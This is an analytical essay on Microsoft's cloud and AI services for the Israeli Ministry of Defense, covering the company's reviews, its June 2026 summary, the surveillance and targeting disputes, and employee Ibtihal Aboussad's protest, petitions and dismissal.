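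Microsoft announced the departure but would not comment on Globes' explanation, which relies largely on unnamed sources. The digital rights group EFF objected that the public should not have to guess whether the departure and the investigation were connected. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Human Rights and Business, states outright that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". That would explain how interviews with dozens of employees missed an archive of this size, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

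### The June 2026 summary

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, according to Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. Instead of publishing Covington's report, the company released its own *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which devotes one paragraph to the investigators' findings. Microsoft writes that their factual findings "remain the same" as in September. It also says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but does not say how the ministry replied.

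In its June 2026 account, Microsoft neither repeats nor withdraws its central claim of May 2025, that it had no evidence of harm to people in Gaza. It also describes its own rules differently. In May 2025 it said they prohibited uses that inflict harm, while in June 2026 it says they prohibit "certain uses", such as the mass surveillance of civilians. The narrower wording may only reflect the narrower subject of the second inquiry, but the latest account does not clear Microsoft of contributing to harm.

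The summary is also hard to reconcile with Globes' reporting. According to Globes, Unit 8200 was "only the tip of the iceberg", and headquarters went on to examine other military units and found uses it considered violations. Microsoft mentions no such units. If Globes is right, the company either treated that investigation as separate from Covington's or did not disclose the results. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that Microsoft also does not mention the staff departures.

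Much of the summary describes new controls. Microsoft is changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, to give more attention to human rights. It will also periodically review its acceptable use policies and how it applies them, to account for new events or changes in a project. Such a review might have made a difference in October 2023, when the military's use of Azure AI services jumped. The company also promises employees clearer guidance and has opened a new channel for their concerns.

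An employee with a security clearance from a foreign government may know what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling managers abroad. Microsoft promises to look more closely at how it manages clearances in certain countries and to give staff clearer guidance. But it also promises to obey every country's clearance laws, so an employee in Israel may still be unable to report this information to headquarters.

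IHRB judges that Microsoft acted more consistently with its own standards than Palantir, an American company that also supplies the Israeli military, and that it "sets the bar for others". The comparison is fair to the extent that Microsoft did cut off a military customer. But many of the new controls were still only planned in June 2026, and none would let the company inspect what a customer stores.

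### Surveillance and targeting

The reviews largely support Aboussad's claim that the military used Azure for surveillance. Microsoft confirmed that the military used Azure storage and AI services, and considered the evidence strong enough to cut off services to a customer. It did not confirm that the stored files were recordings of phone calls; only The Guardian's sources and documents indicate that they were. Microsoft also did not say which AI services the military used. If they included speech-to-text, that would support Aboussad's complaint about her own field of work.

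Aboussad's claim that the technology helped to choose targets has not been established. An anonymous intelligence officer cited by AP and The Guardian's anonymous sources in Unit 8200 support it. The main evidence against it is Microsoft's May 2025 finding, which is weak because the same review also found no breach of the terms of service. Microsoft did not address targeting in September 2025 or June 2026.

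Microsoft said it had found no evidence of its technology being "used to target" people, and some of the disagreement is over what that phrase means. It could mean only that Microsoft's software did not pick targets, and the reporters' sources do not allege that it did. Or it could mean that officers did not use intelligence stored on Azure to help them pick targets, but those sources say they did.

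The best evidence would be logs of who opened which recordings and when, compared with the military's files on particular strikes. The claim would be proved if officers repeatedly searched people's calls on Azure shortly before approving strikes on them, and cited those calls in the target files. It would look doubtful if the files for a large sample of strikes cited only other intelligence. Microsoft may hold some of the logs, but the strike files belong to the military. Covington's full report could at least identify the units and AI services involved, though it would not settle the question.

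### What Microsoft still supplies

In June 2026 Microsoft said it provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including translation. It had given the same list in May 2025, before it stopped supplying certain services to one unit. That change did not end any whole category of service to the ministry. Microsoft also continues to help protect Israel against cyberattacks.

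A month before the summary came out, Amnesty International, EFF and three other groups asked Microsoft for details in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. They complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active, and asked what business it still did with Unit 8200. They also listed other reported users of Azure, including Unit 81, which develops surveillance equipment, and Al-Munaseq, an app that handles Palestinians' permits for work, family visits and medical care. Microsoft's summary does not answer those questions or mention the app.

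Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue the contract due for renewal at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale, with Microsoft mainly providing simple applications such as desktop software. By early December there was no public report of a renewal. They may have renewed it quietly, since the 2024 contract became public only two years later.

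## The call to employees and Microsoft's response to it

Aboussad addresses much of her email to colleagues whose jobs had nothing to do with Azure or the military. She argues that work on any team benefits Microsoft and so allows it to take on military contracts, which in turn pay part of every employee's salary, "no matter how small". She concludes that anyone who does nothing is complicit.

### Does everyone share responsibility?

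The point about pay is true, since Microsoft pays salaries out of its general revenue, but it does little to show that employees are complicit. Based on its share of that revenue, the $133 million contract would account for about $44 of a $200,000 salary. The same reasoning would make every American taxpayer complicit, because the US government arms Israel.

Pay also doesn't explain why speaking up would help, since an employee who signs a petition still draws the same salary. If the money made people complicit, they would have to resign or give it away. Agrawal came closer to that conclusion. She had already given notice when she wrote in her own email that "by working for this company, we are all complicit", as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft terminates jobs of engineers who protested use of AI products*. Aboussad asks only that colleagues speak up, so she seems to object to their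 silence rather than their pay.

Her argument is stronger without the point about money. Microsoft depends on its engineers and could not easily replace thousands of them at once, so they have influence that outsiders lack. If the company is contributing to a grave wrong, and employees can push against it without much personal sacrifice, they are at fault if they stay silent. An Xbox developer has as much of this influence as a speech engineer. This version also fits the campaign's strategy, which Nasr described to The New Arab as putting pressure on executives rather than appealing to their humanity.

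Even so, failing to object is different from building the tool. If the military transcribes calls with the speech engine Aboussad worked on, she helped build something it uses, and improvements she made to the code could have improved its surveillance. Microsoft could have sold the military the same services without Xbox. An Xbox employee and a speech engineer may both have a duty to speak, but the engineer bears more responsibility.

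Some of Aboussad's language, such as "deadly AI weapons", depends on the disputed claim about targeting, but her argument does not. Microsoft's own rules forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and the evidence of such surveillance is much better than the evidence for the targeting claim. Surveillance alone, though, justifies cutting off the services used for spying more readily than ending every contract, including those for email or cyber defence. A colleague who was unsure what to believe in April 2025 still had good reason to ask Microsoft to disclose its military work, because that request was reasonable whichever side was right.

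### The petition

Aboussad asks her colleagues to take much smaller steps than she had just taken herself: sign the campaign's petition, reply to her email to show their discontent, urge senior leaders "at every opportunity" to drop the contracts, and talk to co-workers who may not know about them. Microsoft soon blocked replies to the email.

Aboussad linked to a petition for employees, "We will not write code that kills". The campaign also has a petition for the public, No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, which sets out its four original demands in more detail. The campaign wants Microsoft to disclose its ties to Israel and commission an independent audit of its contracts, services and investments against the Geneva Conventions and its own human rights statement. It also wants Microsoft to call for a ceasefire, which more than 1,000 employees had already requested in an earlier petition,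 and to protect employees' speech and their fundraising on internal platforms.

The public petition also calls on Microsoft to rehire the two employees it fired over the vigil and apologise to them. By August 2025 the campaign was also demanding reparations for Palestinians, according to Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025).

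*How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that, according to organisers, the employee petition had over 2,100 signatures and the public one over 11,000 by 1 October 2025. More than 200 employees had also pledged to refuse support requests from the Israeli military. Microsoft employs about 228,000 people, so fewer than 1% had signed the employee petition. Globes put the number of protesters at 15,000, which is far too high if it means employees. Even the two petitions together had only about 13,100 signatures at that point, and some people may have signed both.

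The protest of 4 April seems to have moved some colleagues. In ScheerPost's *Meet the Fired Microsoft Employees Challenging the Company's Complicity* (2025), an organiser says that signatures on the employee petition doubled in the following weeks. It is impossible to tell how much of the increase was due to the email rather than the interruption, which people around the world had watched.

### AnyVision and South Africa

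Aboussad offers two precedents as grounds for hope. In the AnyVision case, she mistakenly says that Microsoft dropped "contracts" with the company. Microsoft had invested in AnyVision in 2019 through its venture fund. Press reports then alleged that Israel was using the startup's facial recognition to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. In a petition titled *Microsoft*, the Muslim American advocacy group MPower Change urged Nadella to withdraw the money.

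Microsoft commissioned an audit from a team led by former US attorney general Eric Holder at Covington & Burling, the firm it would hire again in 2025. The auditors confirmed that Israel used the software at crossings between Israel and the West Bank, but found that it did not power a mass surveillance programme there. Microsoft still decided to sell its stake in March 2020. It said that minority investors cannot get enough oversight of such sensitive technology, and that it would stop making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition.

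The AnyVision case helps Aboussad more than she seems to have realised. Microsoft gave up its stake in AnyVision because it had too little control, even though its auditors had rejected the main allegation. It has since admitted that it cannot see what the Ministry of Defense does with its software on the ministry's own servers, so the same reasoning could apply to its work for the ministry. But a small stake in a startup is much easier to give up than a large military customer.

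The South African precedent is more remote. The campaign dates Microsoft's divestment to April 1986 but gives no source. Microsoft had listed its shares only the month before, and its annual sales were under $200 million, about a thousandth of their 2025 level. Many American companies were leaving South Africa at the time under pressure from investors and politicians, so even if the campaign's date is right, it is hard to credit Microsoft's own employees with the decision.

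### The dismissal

Microsoft fired Aboussad on a video call on 7 April 2025, citing "just cause, wilful misconduct, disobedience or wilful neglect of duty". She was based in Toronto, and the phrase closely follows Ontario's rules on when an employer can dismiss someone without notice or termination pay, so she probably lost that pay.

In its letter, Microsoft told her she could have raised her concerns "confidentially with your manager, or with Global Employee Relations". It said she had instead set out to gain notoriety and cause as much disruption as possible. It treated her email as an admission that she had acted deliberately. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft 50th anniversary protesters fired*, it also criticised her for not apologising or showing remorse.

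Few employers would keep someone who had interrupted an executive on a livestream, but Microsoft also objected to what Aboussad said. In the letter, as quoted by O'Brien, the company condemned her "hostile, unprovoked, and highly inappropriate accusations" against Suleyman and Microsoft. The objection matters because Aboussad had assured colleagues that Microsoft's human rights statement prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a human rights concern. Such a rule does not oblige the company to tolerate every way of raising one, so it would not have protected her if Microsoft fired her only for the disruption. If the accusations themselves counted against her, the company came closer to what the rule forbids.

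The campaign responds that employees had already tried the internal channels. After AP published its investigation in February 2025, an employee posted it in a forum for raising concerns with senior leaders. More than a dozen others asked whether Microsoft was breaking its own principles, Fortune (2025) reported. Mohamed told The New Arab that the company closed discussions about its work for Israel in such a forum. Julius Shan, whom Microsoft fired after later protests, told Alvarez that companies use these channels to placate workers, although he found them valuable for meeting allies.

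A confidential talk with a manager would not have achieved much either. A manager in speech recognition can deal with a personal grievance but cannot cancel a defence contract, and Aboussad's colleagues would have learned nothing from a private complaint. Still, she overstates her case when she writes that there was "simply no other way to make our voices heard". She could have sent the email without interrupting Suleyman, though fewer people would have read it.

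### The labour board

No labour complaint by Aboussad is known, and American labour law probably did not cover her because she was based in Canada. The vigil firings did lead to a charge at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces labour law at most private companies in the United States. In July 2026 the board's lawyers advised in the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the firings were lawful.

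The law protects employees who act together to improve their situation as employees. The lawyers concluded that the vigil aimed instead to end Microsoft's ties with Israel, draw attention to Gaza and raise money for relief. The campaign's petition included a demand about employees' safety, but the invitation linked to the petition only indirectly, and the lawyers did not think that was enough. They also noted that security staff had repeatedly asked the organisers to move the event off company property.

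The fired employees' side had argued that doing business with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances, and eventually its employees' pay. The lawyers called this link "too attenuated". Aboussad made a moral argument rather than a legal one, but she too relied on a thin connection between the contracts and everyone's pay.

Decker (2026) points out that the advice is not binding, but it shows how the board's general counsel is likely to treat similar cases. Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, thinks a board under a different administration could decide differently.

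According to the lawyers, Microsoft took no action against the organiser in the case for helping to launch the campaign or for distributing its petition. Signing the petition, as Aboussad asked her colleagues to do, was therefore probably fairly safe, whereas sending mass emails and disrupting events was not.

### Blocked words and a new channel

In May 2025 another employee, Joe Lopez, interrupted Nadella's speech at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, and then sent a mass email to colleagues. Microsoft fired him. That week employees discovered that the company was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide", according to Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*.

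Microsoft replied that sending unsolicited email to large numbers of employees at work was not appropriate, and that the company had a forum for people who had opted in to such discussions. It said tens of thousands of employees had received these emails over a couple of days. The campaign called the filter part of a "long tale" of intimidation and censorship.

Microsoft had a fair complaint about the volume of email but chose a poor remedy. It could have limited how many people an employee can email at once, whatever the subject. Filtering for words instead risked blocking an ordinary message from a Palestinian employee about family in Gaza. The filter also failed to stop Nisreen Jaradat, a Palestinian employee who got around the restrictions and sent a mass email in August 2025, according to RTTNews' *Microsoft Fires Two More Employees Over Protests Against Israeli Military Contracts* (2025).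 She was one of four employees Microsoft fired within two days.

That autumn Microsoft added a channel called "Trusted Technology Review" to its internal reporting portal. In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft says employees can use the channel, anonymously if they wish, to report practices that may violate company policy on developing and deploying technology. A dedicated group follows up on reports, and the company's rules against retaliation apply.

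The channel could help an engineer who is afraid to speak openly about a customer storing intercepted calls. It is less useful to someone with Aboussad's aims, because it is for reporting breaches of existing policy, and she wanted Microsoft to change its policy and stop selling to the Israeli military altogether. An anonymous report also does nothing to rally colleagues.

### Did the protests change anything?

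Employees helped prompt Microsoft's first review. The company cited their concerns in its May 2025 statement, and in June 2026 it again listed employees, along with shareholders and the public, among those who had raised the issue. Anna Hattle, another fired employee, told Alvarez that Microsoft published the May statement the same afternoon the campaign sent its petition to executives. The petition may have sped up publication, but it cannot have led to the review, since Microsoft had already interviewed dozens of people.

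The campaign also claims credit for Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to stop providing some services to Unit 8200. Its dossier on the company, *Microsoft Company Complicity Profile*, places the decision three weeks after protesters occupied a plaza at headquarters and held a sit-in in Brad Smith's office. The sit-in was actually 30 days before the announcement, and the plaza protest was about a week before that. Microsoft had announced the Covington review on 15 August, before either protest, so the protests could have influenced how the company handled the review but not its decision to begin one.

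The main change between May and September was new evidence. Employees had protested for over a year, and the first review had ended without Microsoft cutting off any services. Then The Guardian reported a specific use of Azure that broke Microsoft's terms, and the company acted within seven weeks. Smith credited the newspaper. Google's experience also suggests that protest alone is not enough. Dozens of its workers lost their jobs in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, and Google kept the contract.

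The protests probably still made The Guardian's findings harder to ignore. Hattle points out that Smith addressed the issue at a press conference in his office hours after the sit-in there. Employees may also have influenced the company less publicly, because The Guardian relied partly on Microsoft sources and internal documents. The people who supplied that information may have done more to change policy than those who interrupted speeches.

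The change was far smaller than the campaign wanted. By Shan's count, the Israeli military still had more than 600 subscriptions to Microsoft's services after the cut-off.
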